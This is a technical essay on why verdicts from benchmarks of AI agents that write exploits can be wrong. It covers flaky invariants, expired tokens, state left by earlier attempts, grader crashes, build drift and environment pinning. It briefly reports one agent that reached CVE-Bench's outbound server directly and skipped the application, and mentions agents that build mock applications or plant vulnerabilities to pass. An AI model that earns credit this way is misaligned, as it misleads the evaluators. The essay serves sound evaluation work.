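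BountyBench also has runtime invariants, which check that the server responds and that the data remain intact and confidential. When an agent is looking for any vulnerability, breaking an invariant counts as success, so a flaky invariant can confirm a useless exploit. With five independent invariants that each fail by chance in 1% of runs, about 5% of useless exploits would pass. Zhang and colleagues ran each invariant several times and fixed or removed the flaky ones. They also ran their reference exploits in continuous integration, which automatically tests code as developers change it, to check that each exploit could succeed in the agent's environment. The repeated invariant runs did not measure the exploits' trigger rates.

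### Sessions and tokens

After a user logs in, a web application typically issues a token, a string that the browser sends with every later request to prove who the user is. Tokens expire, and some servers lose them when they restart. If an agent copies a token from its own session into an exploit, the exploit may work at first and fail later, even though the vulnerability is still there.

Faulty login checks can also make an invalid exploit look successful. In version 2.0 of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login attempt as a success. They corrected another in which anyone could open the administrator's page without credentials, so reaching it did not show that an agent could break in.

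Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, measured how much a login token helps agents trigger 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker insert database commands through an application's input. The OpenHands agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, triggered 67% of them when the researchers supplied a token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it received no login information. Across all nine combinations of agent and model, the averages were 50%, 28% and 3%. The agents wrote new exploits under each condition, so the drop partly reflects their skill at logging in. A saved exploit with an expired token can't log in again unless its author included a login step.

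### Outside hosts

Some vulnerabilities let an attacker make the server send a request to another machine. To test for these, CVE-Bench runs an "outbound server" and checks whether a request from the application reaches it. If the sandbox blocks that connection or the outbound server is down, the grader rejects a valid exploit.

In the original benchmark, an agent could also contact the outbound server directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept solving a task that required it to build a malicious web server. The agent had skipped the application and sent the request itself over the containers' shared network. The researchers changed the outbound server to accept requests only from the application, which affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

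A health check can depend on an outside host too. Spin, a tool for running small web applications, has a flaw that lets a request choose which host Spin contacts. The health check for Spin in *cve bench* specifies fermyon.com, the website of Spin's developer, and waits up to five seconds for a normal response. It seems to pass only when that website is reachable, so an outage there, or a sandbox without internet access, would make a working target look broken. If the grader uses the same check to detect denial-of-service attacks, which make a site unresponsive, the agent could get credit for an attack it never made.

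### How often set-up fails

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents could build these environments themselves. They ran three agents, each with three 2025 models. Each combination received the source code of applications with 80 known vulnerabilities and was asked to produce a running copy of each. The nine combinations succeeded 20.0% to 38.8% of the time, so in most cases the agent had no working target to try an exploit on.

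OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 set up 75% of the targets with prototype pollution but only 8% of those with SQL injection. Prototype pollution is a flaw in JavaScript libraries, and setting up a target usually requires little more than installing the library. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate for SQL injection to the databases, supporting services and configuration that the affected applications need.

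Even when the researchers supplied a working environment and the exact location of the bug, only 8.8% to 21.3% of the PoCs triggered the vulnerability, although 25.0% to 70.0% ran without errors. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered none of the SQL injection flaws in this test, compared with 67% in the other experiment, where it received a login token. The missing session was probably the main obstacle. A script without a session can exit cleanly and never reach the vulnerable code, so a grader cannot take a clean exit as a sign that it did.

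These percentages measure how well agents from 2025 could build environments, not how often a benchmark's already built and tested environments break. They are more relevant to systems such as CVE-Genie, which build the environment automatically. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. The other 413 cannot all count as set-up failures, because the system also had to produce a working exploit and a sound verifier.

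Ullah and colleagues identify wrong or incomplete installation instructions as a common cause of failed set-ups. The instructions for one version of Lunary, for example, gave incorrect paths to its configuration files. In early experiments the models consistently overlooked such errors, so the researchers added an agent that studies the project before another agent installs it. A third agent reviews the installation logs, partly to catch an agent that has built a mock application or planted the vulnerability itself. Even if an exploit worked every time against a mock application, that would not show that it works against the real one.

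### What earlier attempts leave behind

Even a sound environment changes while an agent works on it. Suppose an application locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. An agent guesses five wrong passwords, then finds a flaw that any logged-in user can exploit. It submits an exploit that logs in to that account with the correct password. If the grader runs the exploit ten minutes later on the same server, the login fails because the account is still locked. Ten more immediate runs would also fail, and the exploit would appear to have a trigger rate of zero.

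Accumulated test records can have a similar effect. If an exploit searches for the victim's record on a page that lists the 20 newest, and the agent has since added 500 test records, the victim's record is no longer on that page. If the test records fill the disk, the application may stop accepting new ones. A crash is easier to notice, unless the service restarts before anyone checks.

State left over from earlier attempts can also help an exploit succeed. An agent might create an administrator account during one attempt, then submit a script that logs in to that account. The script works on this server but would fail on one without the account. The earlier attempt may have used a real vulnerability, but the submitted script does not demonstrate it.

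Reruns measure an exploit's trigger rate only if each one starts from the same state, because leftover state can make the measured rate too low or too high. For example, an exploit that deletes a project every time it runs on a clean target will score one success in ten runs if the grader counts actual deletions and doesn't restore the project between runs. If the grader instead checks only whether the project is absent, an exploit that works 30% of the time will pass about 77% of the ten runs on average, because every run after the first success also passes.

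Automatic restarts can also erase state. *cve bench* keeps its MySQL and MariaDB database files in memory and tells Docker, which manages its containers, to restart a database that stops. After a crash, the database should therefore reload its original records from a stored file, losing any changes the agent made and any settings the environment added after the first start. In the WordPress tasks, for example, a script sets the administrator's name and password when the web server's container starts, but a restart of the database alone would not run that script again.

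### Reset, fresh copy or live target

CVE-Bench checks the live target after the agent has finished. For WordPress, the grader looks for eight outcomes:

- the site no longer responds
- the agent has uploaded the contents of a secret file
- a certain new file exists on the server
- a database table has changed
- the agent has uploaded the contents of a secret table
- the administrator has logged in since the start
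- an ordinary user has gained administrator rights
- the application has contacted the outbound server.

Any one of them is enough. The grader checks the state left by the whole session, so the agent can take many steps without packing them into a script. However, the grader may reject an attack whose effect didn't last. For example, the agent might take the site down but the site restarts before the check, or the agent might change a table and then crash the database, which restores the old contents. The agent also doesn't have to save an exploit, so an evaluator may have nothing to rerun when a verdict looks doubtful.

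Resetting before grading means restoring the target to its original state and running a saved exploit on it. This removes locked accounts and stray records, but also state that a valid exploit may need. For example, an agent might upload a file and wait for a nightly job to process it before taking the final step. If the saved exploit contains only the final step, it fails after the reset, although a real attacker could have carried out the whole sequence. The evaluator can avoid this by telling the agent that the exploit must start from a clean target and by allowing enough time for slow steps. The reset must also cover every service, because a new web server connected to the old database would still have any locked accounts.

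A fresh copy is a second deployment that the agent has never touched. The incomplete exploits that fail after a reset also fail on a fresh copy, as do exploits that rely on a record number or password from the first deployment. An exploit should fail if it uses a password that the agent read from a configuration file during development and cannot obtain that password again, because it skips part of the attack. But a valid exploit can also fail just because the copy uses a different port. Zhu and colleagues now generate CVE-Bench's secrets at start-up from a configurable seed, a number that determines the random values. An evaluator could keep the seed to reproduce a deployment exactly, or change it to test whether an exploit relies on a copied secret.

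CVE-Genie comes close to the fresh-copy approach. Each attempt to reproduce a CVE starts in a virtual machine with a new layer over the same base disk, so changes from one attempt cannot reach the next. Within an attempt, however, the agents that install the software, write the exploit and write the verifier all share that machine, so files or records from exploit development could still be present when the verifier first runs.

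Mixing the approaches can produce false confirmations that neither would produce alone. For example, a grader might check Lunary's live vulnerable copy and then a fresh patched one, after the agent has deleted the named project during testing and submitted an empty script. Because the live copy was not reset, the project is already missing there, which looks like a successful attack. The project is still present in the patched copy, which looks like a blocked attack, so the empty script passes the differential check.

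CVE-Bench's grader for LoLLMS, a web interface for language models, partially resets the application. In the 0.1.0 code, the grader restarts LoLLMS before checking for the eight outcomes but leaves the files as they are. The restart is probably meant for attacks that change a configuration file, since the change may take effect only after a restart. After the restart, the grader waits five seconds. On a slow host the application might need longer, and a denial-of-service check would then find it unresponsive even though the agent had not caused this.

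ExploitGym lets the agent reset the target during its work, so a crash need not end the attempt. The target's final condition also matters less because the agent retrieves a flag, a secret string, as evidence of the exploit. The flag remains evidence even if the service then crashes, provided that a reset does not generate a new one.

For web targets, running a saved exploit in a fresh copy of the target seems the best default, because a pass cannot depend on state the agent left behind. A failure is harder to interpret. If the live target shows clear signs of a successful attack but the exploit fails in the fresh copy, "inconclusive" is a fairer verdict than "rejected".

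### When an attack breaks the grader

CVE-Bench's grader runs in the same container as the web application, so it can easily check for new files or changed settings. However, anything the attack does to that container can also affect the grader.

In *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, Bulanek (2026) claims that this exposure has lowered agents' scores. He founded Penetrify, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and was evaluating an agent on the benchmark. He writes that on several targets the grader crashed or hung after the agent had disrupted the application, and that the benchmark recorded these runs as ordinary failures. He attributes the problem to three faults: code that cannot handle a process that has ended but still appears in the system's process list, a command that an altered start-up file can block, and waits with no time limit.

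Bulanek says he reproduced the first fault without an AI model. The grader confirmed the benchmark's reference exploit on LoLLMS, then crashed when he added a dead process and asked for the verdict again. That would demonstrate a real defect in the version he tested, but not how often the defect changed an agent's score. His main example is a LoLLMS task that returned no verdict in two runs, although the agent had reported serious vulnerabilities in both. A reported vulnerability is not one of the eight outcomes, and Bulanek acknowledges that in other runs the agent found a flaw without achieving any of them. His company also has an interest in a higher score.

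The 0.1.0 code only partly supports his account. Its LoLLMS grader restarts the application with a shell script and does not contain the loop that he blames for the first crash, so that fault must belong to a different version. But the health checks for Cacti, a network-monitoring program, and PrestaShop, an online-shop program, do wait for a response without a time limit. Both programs appear in tasks whose reference exploit causes a denial of service. If an attack stops the server completely, the connection fails and the check ends at once, but if the server accepts the connection and never answers, the check can hang on the outcome it should detect.

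The graders that compare database checksums have another weak point. They open a database connection at start-up and reuse it for the final check. If the attack restarts the database before then, the old connection no longer works and the query should raise an error. Unless another part of the program catches that error or reconnects, the grader will crash after a damaging attack, much as Bulanek describes.

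Bulanek argues that such crashes lower the scores of the most capable agents, because a weak agent leaves the target undisturbed. This is plausible, but other grading errors in CVE-Bench have raised scores substantially. In nine tasks, an earlier version gave credit if a command to pause the database appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. When Zhu and colleagues required agents to extract data instead, success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Bulanek does not offer a corrected score, which would require repairing the grader and repeating the runs.

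A fairly simple repair is to put a time limit on every wait in the grader and have the benchmark record crashes separately from failed attacks. Moving the grader out of the target's container would also help. BountyBench runs its verifiers and invariants from a separate host container, so an attack that hangs the application's processes is less likely to stop the grader too.

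## Dependency and build drift

A target can change over a year even if nobody touches its source code. To compile an old version of a program, a build script typically downloads libraries, tools and sometimes a compiler, and it takes whatever versions the servers have that day. The new build may lack the vulnerability that an exploit triggered last year, or the build may fail.

### Visible and silent drift

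Drift is visible when the build stops with an error or the target doesn't start. *CrossPloit* (2026), a benchmark in which agents adapt PoCs for Python web applications to other versions, describes a typical case. An agent had to build version 3.10.1 of the web library aiohttp, but the package installer first chose version 2.0.0 of another library, yarl, which was too new for that aiohttp. Over five attempts, the agent pinned individual package versions and ran into further conflicts among yarl, two more libraries and the build tools. A compatible combination may still exist, and the exploit never ran, so the right verdict in such a case is "inconclusive".

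Drift produces no error when the build succeeds but the bug behaves differently. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), a language model wrote correct exploit code for sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands as administrator. The exploit failed because Debian 11 had backported the fix, meaning it added the fix to an older sudo release, so the version number still looked vulnerable. A grader that checked the version number and then ran the exploit would have rejected it, and the logs would have shown no sign of a problem with the environment.

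A different compiler can have a similar effect. Suppose a C program tests whether *x* + 100 is smaller than *x*, to catch numbers too large for their type. The C standard lets compilers assume that signed integers never overflow, so an optimising compiler may delete the test. The program then accepts the PoC's oversized number and misuses memory, whereas a build that kept the test would reject the number. Oh and Kim, in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, warn more generally that aggressive optimisation can introduce vulnerabilities that did not exist in the source. Optimisation can also hide a vulnerability. If a program reads past the end of a buffer but never uses the value, the compiler may remove the read, so the sanitizer reports nothing.

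### How common each is

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured visible drift in general software by repeating 5,298 Docker image builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 3,836 (72%) still worked.

Malka and colleagues compared the installed packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals. In half of these images at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, and only 70 images matched completely. Most of the changes were small, and the typical image differed in less than 3% of its packages when the last part of the version number was ignored. But small updates often carry security fixes, so they matter more to an exploit than to most other uses of an image. The comparison did not cover behaviour, so a changed package list shows only that an image could have drifted silently.

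In *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, Zhu and Rubio-González (2023) tested 1,795 ordinary Java bugs from collections kept for research on testing and repair. They repeated the tests about every 12 days for 13 months, and 62.6% of the bugs stopped reproducing at least once. Each bug came in its own stored image, but the scripts inside still downloaded libraries on every run. The most common cause, affecting 730 bugs, was a library server that had stopped accepting an old encryption protocol. Other causes included closed package archives and Ubuntu packages that had moved to a new address. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of such collections, also names inaccessible dependencies as the main reason bugs stop reproducing.

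*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports a failure to reproduce 32 of 150 sampled vulnerabilities, 22 of them because the environment could not be set up. In eight cases the vulnerable version of an open-source program was no longer available, and two PoCs needed packages that had disappeared.

Silent drift seems to be rarer. Zhu and Rubio-González also checked five Java collections once and found 2,849 bugs that still made some test fail on the buggy version and none on the fixed one. The failing tests differed from the original record for only 18 of these bugs. *Where did we fail?* (2026) reports reconstructing 91.8% of 4,628 failing builds of embedded software. The outcome matched the original in 98% of the cases evaluated.

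These counts miss some silent drift because they count a bug that disappears completely as broken. The maintainers of Defects4J, the most carefully curated of the five Java collections, withdrew 29 bugs because Java 8 changed how the programs behaved.

Drift that stops a program with an error can also hide drift that silently changes its behaviour. In *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets*, Ohto, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) reran 37 bugs in programs that use Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. The share of bugs that reproduced with their original cause fell from 62.2% with the May 2022 version of Qiskit to 16.2% with the April 2026 version. Changes in the library's internal behaviour accounted for only 6.1% of the failures they classified, because most programs stopped earlier, often while trying to load a module that had moved.

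The researchers then updated the programs to work with the new Qiskit. For 29 of the 37 bugs, the buggy version again failed and the fixed one passed, but only 22 failed for the original reason. In ten of the other 15 cases, changes in the library's internal behaviour kept the original bug from being reproduced. Qiskit changes unusually fast and 37 bugs is a small sample, so these proportions may not hold for other software. Still, getting an old target to compile does not guarantee that the drift is gone.

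The repair itself may cause silent drift. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) describes Java repair tools that load extra libraries, apparently to get more test suites running. If one of those libraries is an incompatible version of one the program already uses, the tests may behave differently.

### How ARVO rebuilds an old target

ARVO, a collection of vulnerabilities from Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, is a large-scale attempt to reverse drift for security bugs. OSS-Fuzz archives the PoC and the crashing program but not the whole environment used to build it, so anyone rebuilding the program has to reconstruct that environment.

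An OSS-Fuzz build has two stages. The preparation stage creates an image and downloads the project, its dependencies and any tools. The compilation stage runs the project's build script in a container. OSS-Fuzz's own reproducer ran the preparation stage, then swapped in the old version of the main project just before compilation, so the dependencies stayed at their current versions. The swap also discarded any changes that the preparation stage had made to the project's files, such as a generated configuration file that the build script needs.

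Mei and colleagues designed ARVO to interfere with the build as little as possible. It works in four steps:

1. ARVO hooks only the commands that download something and leaves the rest of the build alone, so set-up steps run in their original order on the old source.
2. It sets every dependency to the version in use when OSS-Fuzz found the bug. Where OSS-Fuzz has no exact version on record, ARVO goes by date, which is less precise. It also starts from the matching base image, which supplies the compiler and system tools of the period.
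3. It repairs downloads that no longer work.
4. It runs the PoC on both versions. The vulnerable build must crash and the fixed build must not, or ARVO leaves the bug out.

Many of the dead downloads in step 3 date from 2017 to 2019, when projects were moving their code to new hosts. For example, PCRE, a text-search library, moved to GitHub, but old build scripts still used its previous address. ARVO scans the build log for failed downloads and skips missing files needed only for fuzzing or documentation. If the target needs the file, a person has to find a new address, which ARVO then reuses for every project with the same problem. Mei and colleagues found 53 missing resources over eight years, or about seven a year, so the manual work takes a few hours annually.

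### ImageMagick and its 15 components

The image-processing program ImageMagick shows why step 2 has to cover every dependency. An ImageMagick build combines 15 components, whose interfaces change often. Suppose OSS-Fuzz found a bug in March 2019. Rebuilding the program now with the older OSS-Fuzz reproducer would combine ImageMagick from March 2019 with today's versions of everything else. If a library has since renamed a function that ImageMagick calls, compilation fails. It also fails if a library has switched to a new build system, because the build script still contains the 2019 commands.

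If each of the other 14 components has a 95% chance of still being compatible, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them are compatible is 0.95^14, or 49%. At 90% each, it is 23%. A build that compiles may still have drifted without producing an error. For example, a newer image library might reject the malformed file before it reaches the faulty code in ImageMagick, and the PoC would no longer cause a crash.

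ARVO sets all 15 components to their March 2019 versions. It has to match versions again when it searches for the commit (the recorded change to the source) that fixed a bug. For one ImageMagick bug, the fix was one of 14 commits. Dependency versions that work with one commit may not work with another, so for each commit it tests, ARVO picks the latest compatible versions that existed on the commit's date.

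### What ARVO recovered

Mei and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 OSS-Fuzz bugs and tried to reproduce each with both tools:

| Components in the project | Reproduced by ARVO | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| 5 to 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| More than 10 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All bugs | 81 of 100 | 37 of 100 |

OSS-Fuzz's reproducer failed on all 24 bugs in projects with five or more components, while ARVO reproduced 21 of them. OSS-Fuzz's reproducer also failed on 20 of 47 bugs in single-component projects, which have no other components to mismatch. Outdated compilers and dead download addresses probably explain many of those failures. According to Mei and colleagues, the versions that OSS-Fuzz's reproducer could not reproduce failed to build, so the comparison mostly measures drift that breaks the build.

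With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for ARVO's 81% runs from about 72% to 88%. In the first version of the ARVO paper, from 2024, Mei and colleagues reported much lower rates of 63% for ARVO and 13% for OSS-Fuzz's reproducer. Since both rates rose by around 20 points, the choice of bugs probably affects them substantially. The 37% for OSS-Fuzz's reproducer also describes a tool that is being replaced, because ARVO's reproducer has since become part of OSS-Fuzz.

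The full dataset contains 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects. These are 69% of the 8,921 bugs Mei and colleagues started with. The share is below 81% mainly because the work was unfinished. Some projects, such as LibreOffice, take hours to compile, and finding a fix can require many builds. The latest complete run took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores.

A vulnerability dataset that does not correct for drift ends up with simpler software. Google's dataset of OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities relies on reproducing each bug soon after its discovery. The bugs that appear both there and in ARVO have 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole.

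### How much each step contributes

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Mei and colleagues took the 81 bugs that ARVO had reproduced and tried again with some features switched off:

| Switched off | Bugs still reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 |
| Download repair | 54 |
| Matching base image | 50 |
| Dependency versions | 46 |
| Download repair and base image | 46 |
| Dependency versions and download repair | 42 |
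| Dependency versions and base image | 37 |
| All three | 34 |

Setting the dependency versions matters most, since ARVO reproduces 35 fewer bugs without it. But the features depend on one another. Turning off only download repair loses 27 bugs, yet with the other two features off, it adds only three (37 instead of 34), because code fetched through a repaired link may still fail to compile.

The counts allow a rough breakdown if we assume that a bug fails to reproduce exactly when at least one feature it needs is off. Of the 47 bugs lost with all three features off, 22 need all three, 12 need only the right dependency versions, eight need only the base image, three need only download repair, and two need two of the three. For the 22 that need all three, an evaluator could fix two of the problems, still have no working target, and might wrongly conclude that the bug report was bad.

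The experiment does not turn off step 1, the hooking of download commands. With the other three features off, ARVO did about as well as OSS-Fuzz's reproducer, so hooking probably achieves little by itself. It seems useful because it lets ARVO change dependency versions without breaking the build.

### What the final check can miss

Step 4 detects the simplest silent drift, in which the PoC no longer crashes the vulnerable build. It does not guarantee that the original bug caused the crash, because Mei and colleagues did not require the crash type and address to match the original report. If a drifted library exposes another bug that the same PoC triggers, ARVO may count the original bug as reproduced. The run on the fixed version catches this mistake only if the other bug is also present in that version.

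In a side experiment, the researchers tried to put 177 old vulnerabilities from the ghostpdl project back into a single version of its code and succeeded with 45. In 63 of the 132 failures, a shallower bug crashed the program before the PoC could reach the intended one. The researchers had changed the source on purpose, but a different library version could expose a shallow bug in the same way. An evaluator can catch most such cases by comparing the new sanitizer report with the original. The comparison should allow for small differences because a compiler update can change which functions the report lists even when the bug is the same.

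A crash can also disappear while the bug remains. Mei and colleagues manually checked a sample of the fixes that ARVO had located. Where ARVO and Google's dataset at least partly agreed, every misidentified fix was a change to the compilation settings or to the harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. After such a change, the PoC no longer reached the faulty code, so the bug looked fixed. An evaluator who rebuilds a target with slightly different settings could prevent the crash in the same way and reject a valid PoC.

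### Moving old targets to a newer system

ARVO restores the old environment, but CyberGym-E2E could not keep it because the agent works inside the same container as the target. Current agents typically need a version newer than 2.28 of GLIBC, the system library that most Linux programs use for basic tasks such as reserving memory. Many of the old targets ran on systems like Ubuntu 16.04, which comes with GLIBC 2.23, so the agents could not start there.

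Shi and colleagues therefore first rebuilt each such target in its old environment and confirmed that the reference PoC worked. They then moved the target to a newer operating system and repeated the differential check.

This second check is essential, but it covers only one bug per target. The first stage of CyberGym-E2E credits any sanitizer crash, and moving the target to a new environment may have removed some of its other bugs or exposed new ones. A crash the agent triggers there is real, but it might not have occurred on the system where people originally ran the software.

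The check also provides little evidence about full exploits. GLIBC's heap allocator changed design between versions 2.23 and 2.28. AddressSanitizer replaces that allocator with its own, which shields a PoC from much of the difference. An exploit for a normal build lacks this protection and could easily fail after the same move.

The benchmark also lost some candidates to drift, though it is hard to say how many. The first selection step kept about 1,400 vulnerabilities with clean, well-described fixes. The second step rebuilt the vulnerable and fixed versions, ran the PoC on both, and removed about 15%, leaving about 1,200. Some of the removed bugs failed to build or had a PoC that misbehaved, which may well have been due to drift. But Shi and colleagues also dropped bugs for reasons unrelated to the environment, either because they could not find the vulnerable commit or because it lay more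 than ten commits before the fix.

In another respect, 15% may be too low, because part of the data came from ARVO and CyberGym, which had already discarded bugs that did not reproduce. Drift may also have contributed to the losses in the next step, which cut the set to about 800. In that step, an agent had to build each project's test suite, which often needs extra packages, and it could not always fix the compilation errors.

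### When a bug needs an old library

Suppose an image viewer gets a picture's width from a decoding library and uses it to calculate how much memory to reserve. Version 1 of the library returns whatever width is in the file. A large enough width makes the calculation overflow, so the viewer reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Version 2 rejects any picture wider than 20,000 pixels. The viewer's code is the same in both cases, but the PoC crashes it only with version 1.

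One can call this a bug in the viewer, because its arithmetic goes wrong for a value it accepts. In that case the environment, not the exploit, causes the failure with version 2, and the grader should run the PoC with version 1 and confirm it. Fixing the viewer would be worthwhile even for people who have version 2, because the bug would come back if a later release raised the limit.

One can also attribute the vulnerability to the combination of viewer and library, since the viewer is vulnerable with version 1 of the library but not with version 2. A "confirmed" verdict then has to name the library version. If an agent claims that the viewer is vulnerable as people run it today, and they all have version 2, the correct verdict is "rejected", even though the PoC works with version 1.

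The library's documented guarantees can help decide between the two. If the documentation for version 2 guarantees the limit, the viewer can reasonably rely on it. One of the Qiskit bugs that Ohto and colleagues studied is an extreme case. A program had left out a mathematical step that the old interface required. The new interface performs that step automatically, so leaving it out is no longer a mistake, and no repair of the environment can reproduce the bug under the new interface. But if the limit in version 2 is only a side effect of some other change, the viewer's arithmetic is still defective and would fail on a large enough number.

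Sometimes the faulty code is in a dependency. For one OSS-Fuzz bug, ARVO traced the fix to a submodule, a separate project included in the main project's source. Google's dataset listed only the commit in which the main project switched to the newer submodule. A differential check across that commit would give the right verdict, but an agent asked to patch the main project's code would not find the bug there.

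An evaluator can often determine whether the viewer's patch or the library update prevents the crash by building the vulnerable and the patched viewer with each version of the library, four builds in all. If only the vulnerable viewer with version 1 crashes, either the patch or the update is enough to prevent the crash. If both viewers crash with version 1 but not with version 2, only the library update stops this PoC.

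A differential check that compares the vulnerable viewer using version 1 of the library with the patched viewer using version 2 cannot show whether the patch or the library change stopped the crash. It would confirm the PoC as a trigger for the patched bug even if the patch had nothing to do with the crash. Both builds should therefore use the same library versions, unless the patch itself requires a newer one.

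Treating the bug as the viewer's works well for a benchmark of past vulnerabilities, provided that the task comes with version 1 of the library installed. If the agent has to build the viewer itself and isn't told which version to use, it may get version 2 and report that it found no crash. A grader that marks this as a failure penalises the agent for a correct observation. In open-ended detection, the combination of viewer and library matters more, because the maintainers will want to know whether their users are at risk. They can work this out from a report of "confirmed with version 1, not reproduced with version 2", and can still choose to fix the arithmetic.

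## Pinning an environment, and what the host still changes

A verdict of "confirmed with version 1 of the library" is useful only if someone can restore that version. Pinning an environment means fixing the exact version of every component so that anyone can recreate it unchanged. ARVO has to pin environments years afterward, by working out which dependency versions a project once used. Lee and Brumley pinned them at build time for the 41 V8 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench.

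### Pinning layer by layer

Most images start from a base image, a minimal operating system such as Debian. Build files usually specify it by a tag, such as "debian:12". Debian's maintainers move the tag to a new image whenever they publish updates, so two builds a month apart can start from different files. A digest is a long number computed from an image's contents, so any change to the contents changes the digest. A build that specifies a digest either gets the same base as before or stops with an error. ExploitBench specifies its Debian base by digest.

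The target usually needs packages that are not in the base image. Debian's package manager, apt, normally installs the newest version on the server, so pinning the base image does not set the versions of packages that apt adds later. A builder could list a version for each package, but the list may miss dependencies, and Debian's ordinary servers drop old versions when new ones arrive. The archive snapshot.debian.org keeps dated copies of Debian's packages. Lee and Brumley make apt read the copy from one fixed date, so every package comes from that date, including unlisted dependencies.

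Source code has the same problem as base images, because a branch name such as "main" points to newer code every day. A commit identifier always points to the same code. V8 also depends on many other projects, listed in its DEPS file. Lee and Brumley pin V8 and those projects to the date of the original experiment. They do the same for depot_tools, Google's scripts for downloading and building the code, which are easy to overlook because they are not part of V8 and normally update themselves.

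The compiler needs to be pinned because a newer version may optimise a bug away or introduce another bug. In many projects the compiler is an ordinary system package, so the dated archive pins its version. V8's build downloads its own compiler, and the pinned source determines which version.

Finally, some build tools write the current time into their output, so the same source compiled twice gives two different files. Many tools use the value of the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the clock if it is set. A different timestamp rarely affects an exploit, but it prevents a reviewer from using checksums to show that a rebuilt target matches the original. ExploitBench sets this variable to a fixed value and uses the same date for its Debian packages.

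Lee and Brumley say they pinned "every source of drift we identified" and that future rebuilds will use the same dependencies to the day. In a comparison with other benchmarks, they make the stronger claim that the result is bit-identical. Identical inputs do not guarantee this, since a build tool may, for example, record a directory name or process files in a varying order. Most PoCs would work even if the bytes differed, but an exploit that relies on the exact position of an instruction in the program would need the same bytes.

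The recipe is weakest in how it gets the fixed versions of V8. It compiles the five vulnerable versions from source but downloads the fixed ones prebuilt, so the build works only while that download exists. If the fixed versions were compiled with different settings, a differential check might respond to those settings as well as to the patch.

The same comparison lists CyberGym's dependencies as unpinned and ExploitGym's images as taking packages from live servers at build time. The CyberGym label seems harsh, because many of its tasks come from ARVO, which restores old dependency versions. Both benchmarks run from prebuilt images, so unpinned dependencies matter mainly when someone has to rebuild an image.

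### Finished images and rebuildable recipes

A finished ExploitBench image takes up about 80 GB uncompressed, so 41 of them take up roughly 3.3 TB, minus any files they share. ARVO has 12,276 images, but most of its programs are much smaller than V8, so the total must be far below the nearly one petabyte that many 80 GB images would fill. Somebody still has to pay for the storage and keep the images online.

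A recipe is tiny by comparison. For ExploitBench, a script takes a bug's identifier, looks up the vulnerable and fixed commits, and writes the build instructions to a text file. But each rebuild has to compile V8 five times and depends on several outside servers. Lee and Brumley put the grading software in the top layer of the image, so they can change a prompt without compiling V8 again.

Mei and colleagues provide both images and the code to rebuild the dataset for ARVO. Each image contains the source and the build tools, so a user can recompile the program inside it with one command, for instance to test a patch. A researcher who wants to add different checks to every program can rebuild the dataset from scratch. According to their project page, this also requires Google's cloud tools, account credentials and the bug records from OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz moved its bug records to a new issue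 tracker, the researchers had to rebuild the entire dataset.

A stored program can also help when a rebuild gives a surprising result. When ARVO built a target but the PoC did not behave as recorded, Mei and colleagues ran the PoC on the original program that OSS-Fuzz had archived. If the expected crash did not occur there either, they blamed the bug report rather than the rebuild. They classed 1,519 reports, about one in seven, as false positives. But the archived program ran on a present-day machine, so a change in the host could in principle have suppressed a crash.

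The stored image is the safer choice for grading because it still works after a package server closes. The recipe is a better record of what the image contains, and an evaluator needs it to change anything below the top layer. Keeping only the recipe saves storage, but rebuilding the image then depends on every server the recipe mentions staying available.

### How a kernel setting broke sanitizers in 2024

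A container shares its host's kernel, so even an unchanged image can behave differently after a kernel update. In early 2024, such an update made programs built with AddressSanitizer crash at random, including programs that did nothing.

The cause was a setting named vm.mmap_rnd_bits, which controls how many random bits Linux uses for address randomisation. Dang (2023), in *Re-land 'ASan'*, a change to the sanitizer's code, gives the addresses involved. They are easier to follow in tebibytes (TiB), units of about 1.1 trillion bytes, counted from the bottom of the program's address space:

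1. On ordinary 64-bit PCs, Linux loads a program at about 85.3 TiB plus a random offset.
2. The offset is a random number of 4-kilobyte pages. With 28 random bits, it is at most 1 TiB, so the program starts between 85.3 and 86.3 TiB.
3. AddressSanitizer reserved a fixed region for its own memory allocator, from 96 to 100 TiB. With 28 bits, the program never came near it.
4. With 32 bits, the offset can reach 16 TiB, so the program can start anywhere from 85.3 to 101.3 TiB. If it lands in the reserved region, the sanitizer and the program need the same addresses, and the process crashes during start-up.

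The reserved region covers 4 of the 16 TiB in which the program can be loaded, so about one start in four should fail. *Linux ASLR update crashes AddressSanitizer* (2024), a programmer's blog post, reports a similar rate for C code that had begun to crash on an Ubuntu laptop in about one start out of four or five. The programmer deleted code to find the fault, but even an empty program still crashed. Ubuntu's kernel version 6.5.0-25 had raised the setting from 28 to 32.

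Arch Linux users had run into the problem two months earlier. In *Trivial program segfaults intermittently with ASAN since Linux 6.7*, the programmer Tavian Barnes, posting as tavianator (2024), at first blamed the new kernel release. Another developer pointed out that Linux 6.7 still used 28 bits by default and that Arch's packagers had chosen 32. An evaluator who records only the kernel version would therefore miss the cause, and also has to record the setting.

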